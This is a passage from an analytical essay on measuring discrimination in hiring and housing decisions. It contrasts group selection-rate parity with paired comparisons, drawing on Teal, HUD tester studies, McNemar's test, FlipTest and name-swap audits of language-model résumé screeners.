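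The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that "the principal focus of the statute is the protection of the individual employee". An employer that treats some members of a group well does not make up for the harm to others. The 22 Black candidates who failed the test had no chance of promotion, however generously the state treated the 26 who passed. The agencies' bottom-line provision did not help the state, because it describes how the agencies use their enforcement discretion, not what an employee may claim in court.

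The decision did not establish that the test was unlawful. The state could still try to show that it was related to the job.

In dissent, Justice Powell argued that the majority had confused disparate treatment claims, which concern individuals, with disparate impact claims, which concern groups and have to be judged by the whole process's effect on the group. He also thought it inconsistent that the employees used group figures from the test to show discrimination but denied that the employer could use group figures from the whole process to show the opposite.

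The asymmetry between gaps and parity answers part of this objection. The pass rates prove that at least 25% of pairs were discordant at the test, however the Black and white candidates are paired. A favorable final result gives the employer no comparable proof in its defense. But Powell was right that the pass rates reveal little about the four employees themselves, including whether any of them would have passed a better test.

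Powell also worried that employers would give up testing or resort to quotas. He noted that an employer could escape the ruling by combining the test with other factors in a single decision, since only the final result would then be open to challenge.

That escape route matters more now than it did in 1982 because a trained model often combines test answers, work history and other information into one score, with no separate test for anyone to fail. Since 1991, Title VII has allowed claimants to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This helps claimants when the final selection rates are unequal, but when the rates are equal, they have no disparity to challenge.

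An employer could reproduce G by hiring every finance graduate. The finance requirement has the same pass rate in both groups, so it has no disparate impact. The employer never considers group membership, so there may be no intentional discrimination either. The applicant from B with a 10 would probably have no claim under Title VII, even under *Teal*. If the employer instead deliberately applied opposite cut-offs to A and B, she could bring an ordinary claim of intentional discrimination, and the equal selection rates would not defeat it.

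### Equal rates as a defense to claims of intent

Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports on a related case in which a parents' group is suing over admissions to four selective public middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Students enter a lottery if they do well enough on standardized tests, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. The parents say the district designed this policy to admit fewer Asian American students, while the district calls it a colorblind lottery.

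Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of the applicants. This benchmark is equivalent to statistical parity, because a group's share of the places equals its share of the applicants exactly when its selection rate equals the overall rate.

The parents' lawyers argue that under this benchmark a government can "set specific racial targets, hit them, and avoid even an inquiry" into its intent. Their logic is right, since a school could reach any target while treating individual applicants very differently because of their race, but this doesn't show that Montgomery County did so. The Court agreed in October 2026 to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy is intentionally discriminatory.

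### Comparators in British and European law

British and EU law test for direct discrimination by comparing how two people are treated. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favorably, on grounds of race or ethnic origin, than another person (the comparator) "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of the two cases, apart from the protected characteristic.

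The House of Lords applied an earlier version of this test in *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003). A female chief inspector in Northern Ireland lost the task of appraising junior officers after complaints about how she did it. She compared herself with two male chief inspectors who still carried out appraisals. The judges rejected them as comparators because nobody had made similar complaints about the men. The right comparison was with a hypothetical male chief inspector who had also drawn complaints, and she had not shown that her superiors would have treated him better.

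Unlike a partner in a coupling, a comparator must match the claimant's circumstances, so an employer can't rebut her claim by pointing to somebody else who received the same decision. The comparator can also be hypothetical, and only the claimant needs one, whereas a coupling must include everyone in both groups. Equal selection rates therefore don't guarantee that claimants and their comparators receive the same decision, and a gap in rates doesn't prove that any particular claimant was treated worse than her comparator.

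Under G, the applicant from B with a 10 can compare herself to the applicant from A with a 10. If the employer applied opposite cut-offs because of group membership, this comparison directly shows how she was wronged. The finance version is less clear. If the degree counts as a material circumstance, her comparator is an applicant from A who also studied science, and the employer would have rejected him too. If only the test score is material, her comparator is the finance graduate from A with a 10, who got the job. But she must still show that group membership was the reason for the difference, and the employer's reason was the degree.

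The legal test doesn't specify which circumstances are material, much as the Lipschitz condition doesn't specify the similarity metric. In *Shamoon*, Lord Nicholls suggested that tribunals could sometimes avoid disputes over the right comparator by first asking why the employer acted as it did. An auditor who has only selection rates can't answer that question either.

### Rate audits as a first screen

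The best defense of rate audits is that they are cheap and can prompt a closer look. An agency can compare selection rates at thousands of employers, then ask those with large gaps for test scores, reasons for rejection and evidence that their requirements fit the job. It could also send employers matched applications, where the pairs are chosen before anyone makes a decision.

Comparing selection rates is a good way to detect unfair treatment only if such treatment usually produces a gap. An employer who dislikes applicants from B, or whose software underrates them, will normally select fewer of them. Classifier G is unusual because it accepts a bad applicant from B for every good one it rejects, so no gap appears. A ratio of selection rates near 1 is therefore fairly reassuring if nobody was aiming for it. It is much less reassuring if the employer or developer adjusted the decisions until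 the ratio was acceptable, because the adjustment would bring the ratio close to 1 whether or not it treated individuals sensibly. A published threshold gives employers a reason to make such adjustments.

The Office of Legal Counsel makes a related complaint about the threat of liability. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would expose it to disparate-impact liability. The city could not rely on group results alone to justify harming individuals who had done well on the exam, just as the employer in *Teal* could not rely on good group results alone to defend itself against individuals who had failed an exam.

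The opinion also asserts that nearly every job qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. If so, a sensitive screen would flag most employers, and nearly all the useful analysis would come at the next stage. This is a good reason to choose the threshold carefully and not to treat a flag as a verdict. It is a weaker reason to avoid screening, because the law already lets an employer with a gap in selection rates defend its requirements.

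In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law on this basis, writing that the question under the Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Under the three-step test, though, an employer has to answer that question only after someone has shown a disparate impact. The employer who hires every finance graduate has equal selection rates, so a disparate-impact claim would never require it to explain how finance relates to the job. To catch such cases, an auditor also has to ask whether hiring criteria are job-related at some of the employers that pass the selection-rate screen.

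## Audits that fix the pairs before looking at the decisions

If an auditor sends an employer two applications that match in everything except the applicants' group, the auditor has chosen the pair before the employer decides anything. The employer can't search for a flattering pairing afterwards. The results of $n$ such pairs fit into a table with four counts:

| | B's applicant accepted | B's applicant rejected |
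| --- | --- | --- |
| A's applicant accepted | $a$ | $b$ |
| A's applicant rejected | $c$ | $d$ |

The selection rate is $(a+b)/n$ in A and $(a+c)/n$ in B, so

$$r_A - r_B = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Statistical parity means that $b = c$. Identical treatment within pairs is a much stronger condition, $b = c = 0$.

Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 30 have two accepted applicants, 30 have two rejected ones, and $b = c = 20$. Both selection rates are 50%, so the net difference is zero, but 40% of the pairs are discordant. If we pair applicants with equal scores, the employer who took the top five applicants from A and every second applicant from B produces these proportions.

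### What McNemar's test can detect

The usual significance test for such a table is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It ignores the pairs that agree. Its null hypothesis is that a discordant pair is equally likely to favor either group, and a common version of the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, values above about 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time. Here are four possible results for 100 pairs:

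| $b$ | $c$ | Difference in selection rates | Discordant pairs | $\chi^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 0 points | 40% | 0.03 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 points | 40% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 points | 40% | 9.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 points | 6% | 4.2 |

McNemar's test is a test for unequal selection rates, so six discordant pairs that all favor A are statistically significant, while 40 that split evenly are not. More data would not make an even split significant. With a million pairs and $b = c = 200{,}000$, the statistic is even closer to zero, because the null hypothesis of equal rates is true.

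Testing instead whether $b + c$ is zero requires no statistics, since a single discordant pair shows that it isn't. It is harder to work out how many discordant pairs would occur by chance.

### Gross and net measures of housing discrimination

Since 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored national studies of housing discrimination in which two people, one white and one from a minority group, pose as equally qualified renters or buyers. Each asks an agent about the same advertised home and separately records how the agent responds. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (Turner, Ross and colleagues, 2002) reported on 4,600 of these tests in 23 metropolitan areas.

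The gross measure of discrimination is the share of tests in which the agent favored the white tester, or $b/n$ if A stands for the white testers. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent favored the minority tester, which gives $(b-c)/n$. For a yes/no outcome, the net measure is therefore the difference between the two groups' rates. The table shows some results for Black and white testers.

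| Outcome | White tester favored | Black tester favored | Net measure | Either tester favored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security deposit (renters) | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0 | 10.6% |
| Inspecting homes (renters) | 27.5% | 19.2% | 8.3 | 46.7% |
| Overall treatment (renters) | 49.0% | 41.1% | 7.9 | 90.1% |
| Availability of homes (buyers) | 46.2% | 42.8% | 3.4 | 89.0% |

The figures for overall treatment are high partly because they combine 14 outcomes, ranked by importance, and a difference on any of them can determine which tester the agent favored. For the availability of homes to buyers, the net measure is not statistically significant, even though agents gave the two testers different information in 89% of tests.

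Average treatment of the two groups can also become more equal while matched partners become less likely to receive the same information. The changes that Turner and colleagues report imply that in 1989, agents favored white buyers on availability in about 44% of tests and Black buyers in about 27%. By 2000, the net measure, which is the difference between these shares, had fallen from about 17 points to 3, but the share of tests with any difference had risen from about 71% to 89%.

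Turner and colleagues treat the gross measure as an upper bound on systematic discrimination and the net measure as a lower bound. The gross measure is probably too high because it includes chance differences. For example, someone else may rent the apartment between the two visits, or a distracted agent may forget to mention it. The net measure subtracts the tests that favored the minority tester, which removes these differences if chance favors both testers equally often. But this subtracts too much if agents sometimes favor minority testers because of their race.

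Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, explain how steering could cause this. If agents keep white customers away from some homes and minority customers away from others, race could cause all 40 discordant pairs in the example above, and the net measure would still be zero. They still prefer the net measure because the gross measure could be large without any discrimination. In tests of home sales, the gross measure is often 30 to 40 percentage points higher than the net.

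Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) took the same view in HUD's next study, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, which used more than 8,000 tests and gave gross measures less emphasis than earlier studies had. Results in both directions are still available for some outcomes. According to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013), agents told the white renter about more homes in 27.5% of the Black/white tests and the Black renter about more in 18.5%. The net measure is 9 percentage points, but agents told the two renters about different numbers of homes in 46% of the tests.

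### Testers from the same group

An audit can measure chance differences in treatment by sending two testers of the same race. The annexes to HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* describe a pilot in Baltimore and Miami, with 70 tests in each city, that sent three testers to ask about each advertisement. In half of the tests, two minority testers followed a white tester, and in the other half, two white testers followed a minority tester. Any difference in how the two testers of the same race were treated must have a cause other than race.

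| Outcome, Black/white rental tests | White tester favored | Black tester favored | Same-race difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised home available | 9.9% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| Advertised home inspected | 9.9% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Rental incentives offered | 11.3% | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| Invited to fill out an application | 9.8% | 29.6% | 9.9% |

For most outcomes, HUD found no significant difference between the same-race figure and the share of tests that favored the minority tester. This supports the net measure, because it suggests that when agents favor minority testers, they mostly do so by chance. In the last row, however, agents favored Black testers much more often than expected from the same-race figure, so race may sometimes have been the reason. Pitingolo and Ross do not mention this exception when they summarize the pilot as finding no evidence that the net measure understates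 discrimination.

It is unclear whether the same-race figures count differences in one direction or both. HUD's formula counts both, but HUD prints a second table with different same-race figures for the same tests, which could not happen if both tables followed the formula. The figures therefore probably count only one direction, in which case chance explains about three quarters of the differences in rental incentives. If they count both, the right comparison is with the sum of the first two columns, and chance would explain all of the differences in whether the advertised home was available but less than half of the differences in incentives. There are too few tests for either reading to support a firm conclusion about any one outcome.

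### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a different problem in 1993. Researchers can match testers on the qualifications they know about, but not on everything an employer might notice. Even if these unmatched traits have the same average in both groups, a difference in how much they vary can create an apparent gap.

Suppose an employer adds a score for qualifications to a score for everything else, such as manner and dress, and hires anyone whose total is above zero. The second score follows a bell curve with an average of zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B.

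| Qualifications the researchers give every tester | Share of A hired | Share of B hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 16% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 84% | 69% |

The employer applies the same rule to everyone, but the study finds a 15-point gap favoring B if the testers are weak candidates and a 15-point gap favoring A if they are strong ones. The middle row has no gap, but half the pairs will be discordant if partners' unmatched traits are unrelated. The objection therefore applies to both the gross and the net measure.

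Written applications avoid part of the problem because the researchers control everything the employer sees. But an employer who believes that B's applicants vary more in ways the application doesn't show could still produce these results. The gap would then be less clearly misleading, because the employer would be judging applicants by their group.

### How FlipTest works

Tester studies measure how people respond to invented applicants. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, proposed a method that an auditor can apply to a trained model and data on real people. It has three steps:

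1. Find an optimal transport pairing between the groups, such as women and men. The method works with any measure of distance. In the experiments, Black and colleagues add up the differences in all the features and square the sum.
2. List the people whose decision differs from their counterpart's. The women whom the model accepts although it rejects their male counterparts form the positive flipset, and those whom it rejects although it accepts their counterparts form the negative flipset.
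3. Compare the features of each flipset with those of all women, to see who is affected. Then rank the features by how much, and how consistently, the women in the flipset differ from their counterparts.

The sizes of the two flipsets are the counts $b$ and $c$ from the paired table. Black and colleagues prove that these counts are equal exactly when the model satisfies parity on the data. They also point out that large flipsets of equal size can still indicate discrimination.

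An exact pairing is slow to compute for large datasets and can change a lot from one sample to the next. The audit therefore uses a neural network that takes a woman's features and generates those of a male counterpart. Its training rewards counterparts who are close to the woman and hard to distinguish from real men. A test on two groups of 10,000 drawn from the same distribution measured how many flips this approximation causes by itself. It produced 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, about 3% of the group in total.

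### What FlipTest found

The clearest result comes from the hair-length example of Lipton and colleagues, in which a hiring model uses long hair to bring women's selection rate closer to men's. Black and colleagues trained such a model and tested it on 10,000 men and 10,000 women. The selection rates were close, at 27% for men and 30% for women. But 1,215 women were hired when their counterparts were rejected, and 715 were rejected when their counterparts were hired, so 19% of the women received a different decision from their counterparts. The 715 rejected women tended to have shorter hair and more work experience than women in general.

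These numbers also show a weakness in the generated counterparts. The flipsets imply a 5-point difference between the selection rates of the women and their counterparts, but the difference between the real women and men is only about 3 points. The model must therefore have accepted about 25% of the generated men, compared with 27% of the real ones. This error is small next to the 19%, but an auditor who wants to report both directions accurately should check for it.

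In another experiment, they deliberately built a biased model from Chicago arrest data. Of the 3,683 Black people it marked as high risk, 1,290 had a white counterpart whom it marked as low risk. Only four Black people marked as low risk had a white counterpart marked as high risk. The ranking of features correctly identified narcotics arrests as the source of the bias. This is a good check of the third step, but comparing rates would also have revealed such a lopsided result.

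The FlipTest paper also compares its method with a causal model of law school data by Kusner and colleagues. The causal model's counterfactuals produced 811 flips and FlipTest's produced 835, all in the same direction. This agreement is encouraging, but it may not hold for other datasets.

### Limits of FlipTest

The results depend on the distance. For the employer who hires every finance graduate, all ten pairs flip if the distance includes only test scores, but none do if it gives enough weight to the degree.

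With a single feature, FlipTest pairs people by rank. In an example from Black and colleagues, one group has more prior arrests than the other. FlipTest matches people with one arrest in the group with fewer arrests to people with two to four in the other. (The paper's text swaps the groups, but its results fit this direction.) All 2,572 flips it found went in the same direction. FairTest, an earlier tool that compares people with similar numbers of arrests, found no subgroup with a larger disparity than the population as a whole. Which comparison is better depends on whether arrests are a fair measure of risk, and the choice between pairing by score and pairing by rank involves the same dispute.

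Black and colleagues present flipsets as a starting point for investigation, since there may be a legitimate reason for partners to receive different decisions. They also assume that the model's developer is not trying to evade the test. A developer who knew the distance in advance could train the model to give both partners in each pair the same decision.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

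When a language model screens résumés, the auditor can make the pairs directly by changing only the name. The method comes from labor economics, where researchers send employers fictitious applications with names that suggest different races.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 résumé pairs each, using about 6,000 real US job postings. The résumés in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model had to decide, yes or no, whether the applicant should get a phone screen. The table shows five of the models.

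| Model | Only the white-named applicant advanced | Only the Black-named applicant advanced | Gap in points (white minus Black) | Discordant pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
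| Gemma-4-31B-it (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

Gao and colleagues emphasize that the one model from 2023 favored white names, while each later model either favored Black names or showed no significant gap. They interpret the small gap for GPT-5.4-mini as a sign that newer models are moving toward neutrality.

GPT-oss-120b has no significant gap, but it decided differently on 2,803 pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name. Gemma-4-31B-it has a significant gap but decided differently on only 547 pairs. An auditor who relied on McNemar's test would flag Gemma and pass GPT-oss, even though changing the name was about five times as likely to change GPT-oss's decision.

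GPT-oss-120b also advanced only 13% of applicants. About 45% of the applicants it advanced had a partner with the same résumé whom it rejected. This figure is the discordant share divided by the sum of the two selection rates.

How much of this is due to race is uncertain. Gao and colleagues did not compare two white names with each other, or two Black names, so a model that responds erratically to any name change could produce the same counts. They set the models to choose the most likely answer and describe the output as deterministic, but such systems can still give different answers to the same prompt.

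### Rerunning the same name

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of randomness. They had four language models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and the models processed every version twice. The first three sentences of each summary described the applicant's experience, and the fourth evaluated how well it fit the job.

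They then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate applicants from 1 to 10. If $k$ of the eight versions reach a cut-off, $k(8-k)$ of the 28 pairs are discordant. The table shows the average share of discordant pairs at a cut-off of 6, for summaries written by Gemma.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
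| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups received significantly higher scores than others when the judges read the résumés. When GPT-4o-mini read only the evaluative sentences, the differences between groups were no longer significant, but discordance rose from 5.6% to 8.8%. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability and warn that an ordinary audit of group differences would not detect it.

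Their repeated runs suggest that names were not the main cause. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large change in the tone of the evaluative sentence, running the same name again also produced an unusually large change. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the overlap would have been only about 20%. Changing the name mostly affected résumés on which the models were already inconsistent. An applicant might reasonably object to an inconsistent decision, but that is a different complaint from racial discrimination. It is also easier to investigate, because an auditor can find most of the unstable cases by rerunning the model without knowing anyone's group.

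An audit can also usefully compare résumés that have names with the same résumés without names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a name raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others. One model scored the same finance résumé higher with Black, Hispanic and white names than with no name. Comparing only named résumés would miss an effect that is the same for every group.

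### What name swaps miss

Swapping names, like changing only the recorded group, can't reveal bias that works through features both versions share, such as a degree, hobbies or writing style. A model that penalizes schools whose students are mostly members of B would pass with no discordant pairs.

Removing or swapping names doesn't completely hide a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews research in which models recovered demographic information from the prose of résumés without names, and in which they made racist decisions based on dialect alone. If the rest of a résumé suggests that the applicant is Black, giving it a typically white name creates a mixed signal, so the pair doesn't show how the model treats ordinary white applicants.

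Names can also suggest social class. If a model associates the distinctively Black name in a pair with a poorer family than the white name, the auditor can't tell whether the model is responding to race or class. Some would reply that class associations are part of how racial discrimination works, much as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that one can't separate a social category from its supposed effects. An auditor could at least use several names from each group that suggest different class backgrounds and report whether the results change.

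The choice of cue and question can matter as much as the choice of model. The same review describes an analysis of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias. It also describes Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the choice between rating and ranking applicants made about as much difference as the demographic cues.

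### What a report on pairs would need

None of these studies sets a standard for reporting on pairs. The following list is an inference from their results and from the mathematics of pairings:

1. The auditor should choose the pairing before seeing the decisions and explain why partners are alike in ways that matter for the job. Publishing the choice in advance would let others check this, but if the developer learns of it before finishing the model, the auditor should keep some of the pairs secret.
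2. The report should give $b$ and $c$ separately, along with the number of pairs. It should also say how often decisions differ when the auditor repeats the same application or compares two people from the same group.
3. For real applicants, the report should include the cost of the cheapest agreeing pairing and compare it with the cost of the closest pairing overall.
4. The report should show the results under several defensible pairings, especially if people disagree about why the groups' scores differ.

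The table applies this to the original twenty applicants, who have scores from 1 to 10 in each group. One pairing matches equal scores. The other assumes that worse schools lowered B's scores by two points, so it matches a 3 in A with a 1 in B, a 4 with a 2, and so on up to a 10 with an 8. This leaves two people in each group without a counterpart, which is why $b$ and $c$ can differ even though the selection rates are equal.

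| | Classifier F | Even scores in B | Classifier G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rates in A and B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Equal scores, 10 pairs | $b=0$, $c=0$ | $b=2$, $c=2$ | $b=5$, $c=5$ |
| Two-point adjustment, 8 pairs | $b=2$, $c=0$ | $b=2$, $c=1$ | $b=3$, $c=3$ |
| Cheapest agreeing pairing, points per pair | 0 | 2 | 5 |

G has the most discordant pairs under both pairings, so critics can object to it without agreeing on how schooling affected the scores, but the verdict on F depends on what that effect was.
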